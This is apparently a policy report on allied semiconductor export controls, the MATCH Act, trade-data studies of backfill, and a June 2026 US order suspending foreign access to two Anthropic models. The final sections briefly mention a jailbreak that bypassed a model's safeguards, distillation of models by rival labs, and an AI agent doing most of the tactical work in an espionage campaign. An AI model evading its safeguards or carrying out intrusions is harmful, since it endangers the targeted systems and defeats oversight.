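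In September 2025, the Commission got around the deadlock by adding quantum computers, some advanced chips and several types of chipmaking equipment to the common list without a formal Wassenaar decision. It relied instead on what member states had already agreed with like-minded partners. It used a delegated regulation, which lets the Commission amend an annex itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The new entries took effect that November.

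All 27 EU countries now require licences for the added items, but national officials still decide whether to grant them. The EU can therefore agree on which items need a licence without agreeing on which sales to refuse, and the United States mainly wants refusals.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Some members of Congress think quiet diplomacy has left too many gaps in allied export controls. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give allies a deadline to align their controls with American ones. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and a companion bill, the *MATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), followed on 13 April.

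As introduced, both versions of the bill would give American officials 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and Chinese factories covered. The equipment list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its precision, and certain etching and deposition tools. Officials could add other tools if China does not make comparable ones in volume. Under the Senate version, China would meet that standard only if its production met at least 75% of demand in China and the other countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers outside those countries considered the Chinese tool at least as good as the market leader's.

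The Act would have officials begin talks at once to persuade each supplier country to do two things:

- refuse licences for all sales of the listed equipment to China and other countries of concern, and for servicing it there;
- refuse licences for almost any chipmaking item or service going to specified factories, including those of Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

Both versions define servicing broadly to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. They also exempt existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies such as Samsung and SK hynix.

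Allies would have 150 days to comply. Officials could extend this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking concrete steps. If the ally still had not complied, the Commerce Department would have to place its equipment under American jurisdiction and apply the restrictions itself, either by controlling the machines directly or by restricting the American components that go into them. Dutch exporters would be very unlikely to keep their current exemption from needing an American licence if officials decided that the Netherlands had failed to match American controls.

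The two versions differ in how much they leave to diplomacy. Under the House version, officials would list the allies that had not complied, and the United States would then impose controls on them. The Senate version would first require officials to certify, for each such ally, that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm national security. It also calls a negotiated agreement with "positive incentives" the best path. The House version would expire after five years, while the Senate version has no end date. Under both, the United States could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

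The deadline for the equipment controls is tight but plausible. The Dutch government published its 2023 rule about five months after the January understanding, although negotiations had begun well before then. The factory controls would be harder to meet, because EU governments would probably have to agree on sanctions to block all sales to a named company. The bills accept other policies with "the same practical effect", so the Dutch government might comply by quietly refusing licences for everything already on its list. But that would not cover unlisted items or much of the servicing.

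### Where the bill stands

Congressional leaders have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. A delay still seemed possible on the morning of 8 December. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the measure too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027.

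The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill later that day. It contains the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) adds that the text keeps the exemption for existing foreign-owned factories in China. The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days.

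### How the allies have replied

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left talks in Washington visibly irritated, according to NL Times (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.

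Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with key parts. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. He also said that European controls were effective, with "no leakage".

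ASML, which has a commercial interest in opposing the bill, argues that it would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster.

The Japanese government has run no public campaign comparable to the Dutch one, although Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron are exposed too. It may object less, or it may prefer to negotiate privately, as it did in 2023.

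### Why allies hesitate

Sales are the most obvious reason. China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, compared with about 16% from the United States, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Stanciuc gives nearly a third for the same year, and IO+ gives about a fifth, without a date. The figure depends on the period and probably on whether it includes servicing as well as machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which is best treated as an upper limit because it is close to ASML's total annual sales in China.

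Lithography machines need regular calibration and spare parts, so each one brings in revenue long after its sale. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can already make, whereas a ban on new machines limits how fast they can grow. This is why supporters of the bill want a servicing ban, and why China would probably see it as a more hostile step than the 2023 controls.

China could retaliate against the Netherlands more easily than against the United States. It has restricted exports of critical minerals before, and in April 2026 it issued regulations that combine its legal tools for such disputes. In 2025 it halted exports from the Chinese operations of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which disrupted carmakers as far away as Mexico. The Chinese government has already denounced the American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US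 chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act would also remove some of the discretion that protected allies in 2023. American officials would have to report to Congress every year on what each ally controls and certify that licence applications face a policy of denial, which would make it harder for the Dutch government to keep its licensing policy vague.

CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, rely heavily on ASML machines. *New Momentum, Old Problems* also warns that cutting them off could raise memory prices during a severe shortage. The effect on AI would be mostly indirect, since neither company is a major supplier of the high-bandwidth memory in American accelerators.

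Allies also have reason to doubt that American policy will last. The United States now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers while it asks the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China. *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. American tariffs on European goods and threats against the territory of a NATO ally have added to these doubts. If the Dutch government tightened its controls this year, an American president could trade away the equivalent American controls next year.

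### Why they might still agree

An act of Congress would be harder to give up in negotiations than a Commerce Department rule. One of the other two bills in the defence package would also stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. American companies would then bear more of the cost, as they did in October 2022. But the United States already blocks most of these sales, and the ban would not by itself stop sales of the H200.

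In its endorsement of the *MATCH Act* (2026), the Washington advocacy group FDD Action presents the bill as closing a gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers have given up Chinese customers whom foreign competitors can still serve, which the bill's supporters consider unfair and dangerous. Many European governments share the security concern, at least about the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has repeatedly tightened its own controls since 2019, so it objects less to restricting exports to China than to another country setting the restrictions.

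Dassen's warning about Chinese rivals is plausible, but China has strong reasons to replace foreign machines whatever the Netherlands does. Since December 2025 it has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, with some temporary waivers. Chinese lithography machines still meet only about 1% of the country's needs. New Dutch restrictions might speed up the replacement effort somewhat, but they would also deprive China of machines it cannot yet make. ASML's Chinese sales may shrink in the long run anyway, so the Netherlands would give up less by agreeing to new restrictions now.

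The most practical reason for the Netherlands to match American rules is to keep control of licensing. Dutch officials would still handle the applications and could loosen the policy later, though at the risk of renewed American controls. If the Netherlands refused, the Commerce Department could block the same sales by restricting American parts, such as the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego. The Dutch government made a similar choice in 2024, when it brought the two older immersion models under its own licensing. At that time it had to require licences for machines that the United States already controlled, but the MATCH Act would require it to refuse nearly all of those licences.

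## What trade data show about controls imposed alone and together

Economists have used customs records to measure how far backfill weakens export controls. A simple model makes their results easier to interpret.

### How much a coalition can deny

This illustrative model uses made-up numbers. A coalition of countries supplies a share S of the equipment that Chinese factories buy, then stops selling to them. Suppliers outside the coalition replace a fraction r of the withheld equipment, so China loses S(1 − r) of its supply.

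If one country has 40% of the market and its competitors replace 60% of its lost sales, its controls deny China 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the supply. If three countries have 95% of the market and outsiders can replace only 10% of their lost sales, their joint controls deny China 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. A new member raises the combined market share (S) and lowers the fraction of sales replaced (r), because it no longer backfills the others' lost sales. A sole supplier, such as ASML for EUV machines, has an S of 1 and an r of 0, so the denial is complete without any partners.

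Each member nevertheless gains by leaving. Suppose the three countries supply 40%, 30% and 25% of the market. If the smallest leaves, S falls to 0.7, and r might rise to 0.4 because a capable supplier is now outside. China then loses only 42% of its supply. The country that left regains its own 25% of the market and can compete for the 28% that outsiders take over from the other two. It also keeps whatever security benefit the others' restraint still provides. All three have this incentive, even if each would rather see the coalition hold than collapse. The MATCH Act is meant to remove the incentive by having the United States block the sales of a country that stays out.

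The model treats all equipment as interchangeable, but a chip factory needs lithography, etching and deposition tools together, so a coalition that controls just one of these steps can hold back the whole factory. The value of r also rises over time as Chinese toolmakers improve.

### What happened to exports after the American controls

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, provides the broadest measurement. It uses monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. The data cover 32 product codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and related parts, and two for wafers.

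The study matches these codes to four waves of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Only the last two waves covered equipment, and they affected five of the 17 equipment codes. The study leaves out controls on particular companies, such as those imposed through the Entity List.

Bonnet and colleagues use a triple difference to separate the effect of the controls from other changes, such as a boom in Chinese factory building. They compare exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China, before and after each control. Suppose that European exports of a controlled tool to China double while those of uncontrolled tools rise 20%, and that exports of both types to other countries grow at the same rate. They would attribute an increase of about 67%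 to the controls, because 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.67.

The controls also started at different dates for different products, so a standard regression may compare a newly controlled product with one controlled earlier whose exports are still adjusting. To avoid this, the paper also uses a staggered version, which compares each product only with products that were never controlled or not yet controlled. The main results come from the standard version, and the staggered one shows how the effect developed month by month.

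American chip exports to China fell by 21.6%. Equipment exports from the other six economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year above the average before the controls. The table gives the changes by exporter, calculated from the coefficients in Bonnet and colleagues. Figures in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Exporter | Equipment to China | Chips to China |
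|---|---|---|
| United States | (+19%) | (−21.6%) |
| EU | +139% | (−8%) |
| Japan | +65% | (−16%) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | (+24%) | (+17%) |
| Malaysia | (+11%) | (+1%) |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The regressions estimate changes in the logarithm of exports, so a coefficient β means a percentage change of 100 × (e^β − 1). The coefficient for the six economies' equipment exports is 0.508, a rise of 66.2%, and the coefficient for American chip exports is −0.243, a fall of 21.6%. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly a 38% to 100% rise for equipment and a 39% fall to no change for American chips, so the intended fall in chip exports is less certain than the unintended rise in equipment exports.

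Bonnet and colleagues also calculate the export tax or subsidy that would have had the same effect. They divide the percentage change in exports by the trade elasticity, which is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 5, a common value for manufactured goods, the fall in American chip exports is equivalent to a 4.3% tax, and the rise in the other economies' equipment exports to a 13.2% subsidy. With an elasticity of 3, the figures are 7.2% and 22.1%.

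These equivalents are rough because the division works well only for small changes. With a constant elasticity of 5, a price cut of just under 10% would raise exports by 66%. An average also doesn't show which sales a control affects. A 4.3% tax would slightly discourage all chip sales, whereas the American rules blocked most sales of the fastest chips and did not restrict ordinary ones.

The rise in equipment exports was small at first and grew after about eight months. It was larger after the November 2023 controls (74.2%) than after those of October 2022 (28%). The paper concludes that coordinated controls may work better than unilateral ones.

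### Did foreign toolmakers replace American ones?

The study gives good evidence that American controls did not reduce China's total purchases of chipmaking equipment. In December 2023, China's imports of such equipment were almost double those of a year earlier. It is much less clear that allied companies were filling a gap left by American ones.

American equipment exports did not clearly fall, so foreign companies may have had few lost American sales to replace. Without the controls, though, American exports might have grown as fast as other countries' did, in which case foreign companies did take sales that would have gone to Americans. Chinese demand for exactly the controlled types of tool may also have grown for other reasons, which the main regression cannot fully rule out. A stricter version that accounts for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups reduces the estimated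 rise from 66% to about 37%.

Much of the European increase cannot have been backfill. Lithography machines made up 99% of the chipmaking equipment that China imported from the Netherlands in 2022, according to *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi. American companies do not make advanced lithography machines, so a Chinese factory that bought one from ASML was not replacing an American tool. The factory was more likely expanding, and would also have needed etching and deposition tools.

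Some of the exports from Singapore may be sales by American companies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with exports from the United States. Sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, so about two-thirds of the equipment sold that year was shipped from other countries. Applied Materials and KLA have plants in Singapore, and Lam Research has its largest in Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally moved shipments abroad to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States.

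Stockpiling may also explain some of the increase. Chinese companies knew by early 2023 that Dutch and Japanese controls were coming, so they had good reason to buy before the controls took effect. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed their earlier purchases. If stockpiling explains much of the increase, that part resulted from allies coordinating slowly and with plenty of notice, and it does not show what happens when allies refuse to coordinate.

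ASML has since attributed the surge instead to a backlog of Chinese orders that it had not filled before 2022, as heise's *Lithography systems* reports. In October 2025 its finance chief, Dassen, ruled out stockpiling because the machines were already in chip factories, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. But factories could still have ordered the machines early for fear of new controls and installed them promptly.

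ASML's later sales fit either account. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that China's share of those sales rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. ASML (2025) then predicted a significant decline in its sales in China for 2026. By October 2026, it expected China to make up about 20% of the year's sales, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

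The dates are the most serious problem for the conclusion about coordination. Japan's controls began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, so the three governments were already acting together by the November 2023 wave, yet the largest increase in equipment exports followed that wave. The data end too early to conclude from this that coordination failed. ASML could still ship many machines until the end of 2023, and the figures stop in August 2024 for most exporters and even earlier for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

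Studies disagree about how the American controls affected equipment exports to China. Hayakawa and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hayakawa alone, which found that the controls reduced exports from the United States and the Netherlands but not from Japan. Bonnet and colleagues find no clear fall in American exports and a large rise in European ones. Differences in the periods and product codes studied could explain some of the disagreement.

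Russia is a better example of coordination in the same data. Under the sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the six economies' exports of controlled chipmaking equipment to Russia fell by more than 99%, and their exports of controlled chips fell by about 93%. Bonnet and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effects of export controls from those of the other sanctions. Their figures also leave out goods that reached Russia through other countries. Still, the fall suggests that suppliers can nearly stop direct sales when their governments all want them to, though these suppliers could give up sales to Russia far more easily than sales to China.

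### Japan's own controls

Japan's controls of July 2023 allow a more direct test of what happens when an ally also imposes controls. Hayakawa and colleagues used monthly data on Japanese exports from January 2021 to December 2023 to compare sales to China with sales to the 42 countries for which exporters could still use simplified licences.

Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by about 21% between the announcement of a licence requirement in March and its enforcement in July. After enforcement, they were about 75% above their level before the announcement. Both estimates account for other trends, including a possible effect of the American rules. The first increase could reflect early buying, but the second is odd, because the requirement should not increase sales of the goods it restricts.

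The paper's explanation is that trade codes are too coarse. Japan's customs service puts all the main chipmaking machines under a single code, but the new rule covers 22 narrowly defined types. Sales of unlisted machines could easily have grown by more than sales of the listed ones fell.

Chinese import statistics split the same machines into ten codes, and the results are more mixed. Imports from Japan of physical vapour deposition tools, which coat wafers with thin films, fell by about 65% after the controls took effect. Imports of steppers, a type of lithography machine, rose to about five times their earlier level. These may have been older models outside the controls, which Chinese factories may use to make power chips for electric cars. The ten codes still combine controlled and uncontrolled machines, so the effect on the controlled tools alone remains unknown.

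In the same statistics, imports under one Dutch lithography code rose to about six times their earlier level after the Dutch controls began. The data end in December 2023, when ASML's permission to ship many of these machines ran out, so they mostly capture the rush before the deadline and cannot show how well the controls worked afterwards.

### An American rule that others did not undercut

A unilateral control can reduce supply if the government chooses the right products. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. Officials had proposed to cover 77 product codes but dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

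Relative to the comparison group, China's imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% of their earlier average. Its imports of them from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so suppliers elsewhere replaced only part of the loss. The selection of products probably helps explain this, because officials considered during the review whether China could get each item from another country and so were more likely to keep controls on products with a low r.

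The rule also encouraged Chinese innovation. The affected companies increased their spending on research and development by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their domestic suppliers more than quadrupled their applications for patents related to the controlled goods. Patent counts measure effort rather than success, and the study does not establish how many of the resulting products matched foreign ones. But the finding suggests that coordination has a drawback the model leaves out. If a coalition cuts off access to foreign substitutes, Chinese companies have even more reason to develop their own.

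### What controls cost the suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happened to American companies when the United States restricted sales to their Chinese customers through the Entity List and two similar lists. Around the time of a listing, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict. This cost the average affected supplier $857 million in market value, and all affected suppliers a total of $130 billion.

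The affected companies also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on. Over the next three years, the affected companies did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Meanwhile, non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies earned more. This is the gain from staying outside a coalition, although the study covers many industries besides chipmaking.

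The share-price losses reflect investors' expectations in the weeks around each listing, but toolmakers' sales turned out well. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, including a part-year estimate for 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that five leading American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers sold $38 billion of products and services to China in 2024. That was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of their revenue. China's share ranged from 36% at ASML and Applied Materials to 44% at Tokyo Electron, according to the committee's Democrats.

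ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that differences between the three countries' rules gave non-American companies some advantage, letting them sell to certain Chinese firms that American companies could not serve. But the market was growing so fast that American companies could lose individual customers and still increase their sales. CSIS concludes that the controls mainly changed what China bought and left total demand about what it would have been without them. Chinese factories bought fewer advanced tools and more older ones.

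### How far Chinese chipmaking has advanced

The controls aimed to limit advanced chip production, so rising sales of older tools do not by themselves mean the controls failed. Bonnet and colleagues find no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, but their production figures do not separate advanced chips from ordinary ones.

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share in China. They supplied 9.6% of the equipment that factories there bought in 2023, by CSIS's count, or 15% by Bernstein's. Their share had reached 21% by the second quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The latest figures, in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, are 23% by value and 35% by installed equipment. The share of installed equipment was about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), *Chinese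 chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Chinese tools are probably cheaper on average, which would explain why their share is lower by value. These sources use different methods, so the trend is more reliable than the exact size of the increase.

China's progress in chipmaking tools varies widely by type. According to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), China's share of the world market in 2025 was 12.6% for tools that polish wafers, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition, and 0.2% for lithography. Its share grew fastest in ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, rising 2.8 percentage points in a year. Chinese companies lost market share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools.

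China's chip toolmakers have grown without gaining much profit. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the country's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. Low margins are weak evidence that the expansion will stop, because they matter less to companies with state support.

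The most important development of 2026 may be in lithography. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reported in July that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines and was due to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT by the end of the year. A month earlier, the forecasting group AI Futures Project had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

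The report relies on two unnamed people, and a first delivery is little evidence that a machine can run reliably for months in a busy factory. The forecast could still be right, because a few early machines are not commercial-scale production. Analysts in Liu (2026), *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, saw ASML's dominance as safe unless the United States intervened. But if the machines work, a ban on Dutch immersion machines would become less effective over time.

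It is hard to say how much of this progress the controls caused. CSIS points out that China's 2015 industrial plan already called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, so the first goal is running late. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before and after the main American controls. Yet the threat of controls clearly changed behaviour. In 2019, when no significant American controls yet applied to it, YMTC began a campaign involving more than 800 staff to remove American technology from its supply chain. The later controls gave Chinese companies more reason to replace foreign tools but also cut them off from American parts and expertise.

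### What this means for AI

The trade studies provide even less evidence about China's AI capability. Customs records show where a chip was shipped from, and TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a fall in American chip exports reveals little about AI accelerators. The 26% fall in Taiwan's chip exports to China is more relevant, but the product codes include processors for phones, cars and many other devices.

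Chipmaking equipment matters for AI because it limits how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make. Without EUV machines, a factory can still reach 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion machine, but this takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Each machine therefore produces fewer good chips, though a factory can partly compensate by buying more machines. This is why the large Dutch sales since 2023 matter for AI, even though they included no EUV machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in 2025 that American controls had impeded China's advanced production "with some success" but had significant gaps.

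Besides using chips made in China, Chinese AI developers can use imported chips, including the H200s that the United States now licenses, and rent computing power abroad. The quality of their models is therefore a poor measure of how well the equipment controls have worked. A better measure would be the number of working AI accelerators that Chinese factories produce each year, which customs data do not record.

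## How the American order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from AI models

Until June 2026, the United States enforced its AI export controls almost entirely on hardware, such as chips and the machines that make them. Then, for 18 days, it applied them to two AI models that people around the world were already using.

### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic made both models. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company had released it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

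The dispute began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told officials about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites press accounts of a 90-minute ultimatum.

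The Commerce Department's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

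A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not restore access to Fable. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange. Fable came back online worldwide on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

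Few people were involved in the decision to issue the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Fable to check some code. The request travels to a data centre in the United States, the model computes an answer there, and only the text of the answer travels back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that would let someone run a copy, never leave Anthropic's servers.

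American export law had not previously covered this kind of use. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have extended controls only to the weights of the most advanced closed models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

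Lawyers have raised several objections, including one about the rule on "deemed exports", which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads a reply has received neither. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

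The department's past practice also counts against its authority over remote access. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

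The order's scope is even harder to defend, because the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians working in the United States.

Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that access to a model can transfer some of its capability without transferring its weights, through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The second is that the answers may be controlled. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working exploit code might qualify. But this would justify blocking only dangerous answers. Rozenshtein concludes that a total ban on foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides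 disagreed about whether they did.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably leaves unsettled whether using a model is an export. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power avoided that question by attaching conditions to shipments of chips. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS established that using a model is an export, the agency could apply the same reasoning to many other American cloud services.

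### Government access before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to promise a lighter approach. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials test a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

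The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, sees it as a standardised version of what developers already did, since OpenAI had its own programme for giving trusted defenders early access. Just Security says that the president could not have created a licensing system by order without a supporting statute.

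Events soon cast doubt on whether the process was "voluntary". On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. OpenAI objected to the process becoming the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). The government cleared a broad release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar criticism from the right, describing the executive order as the start of an involuntary preapproval system.

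The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it, and in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) wrote that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

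Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to developers that refuse to take part. No American law makes it illegal to release a model without approval. But the Commerce Department has shown that it can impose a licence requirement on one company in an afternoon, and developers have to consider that when planning a release. The government therefore has much of the power of a licensing law, without the published criteria and appeals that such a law would normally include. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

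### How Europe reacted

Within days, politicians across the French political spectrum raised concerns about dependence on American AI. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the episode further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

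Companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers, though it is unclear how many have switched.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone. It then turned to export control because no other law could stop a release as quickly, and export law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. The models became unavailable in Chicago as well as in Paris. Christakis still criticises the nationality test because it cut off a French hospital's security team but did not cover an American criminal.

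This account of the motive is convincing, but Macron's warning doesn't depend on it. A European customer loses access to the model whether or not Europe was the target, and the next order might include a way to keep American users online. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a subtler restriction, in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model.

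No ally is publicly known to have received a guarantee of access since June. The exemptions of 26 June applied to listed organisations, and the letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement but did not rule out reinstating it.

### Access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that every state without its own frontier developer should treat this as a security problem. Their argument has three main premises.

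Access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the AI agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, within 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. Models also help defenders. In July 2025 a Google agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and engineers fixed it before attackers could use it. But most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, so losing a frontier model would do limited harm today. The paper describes the exposure as a future one and acknowledges that much of its evidence on attacks comes from Anthropic's own reporting.

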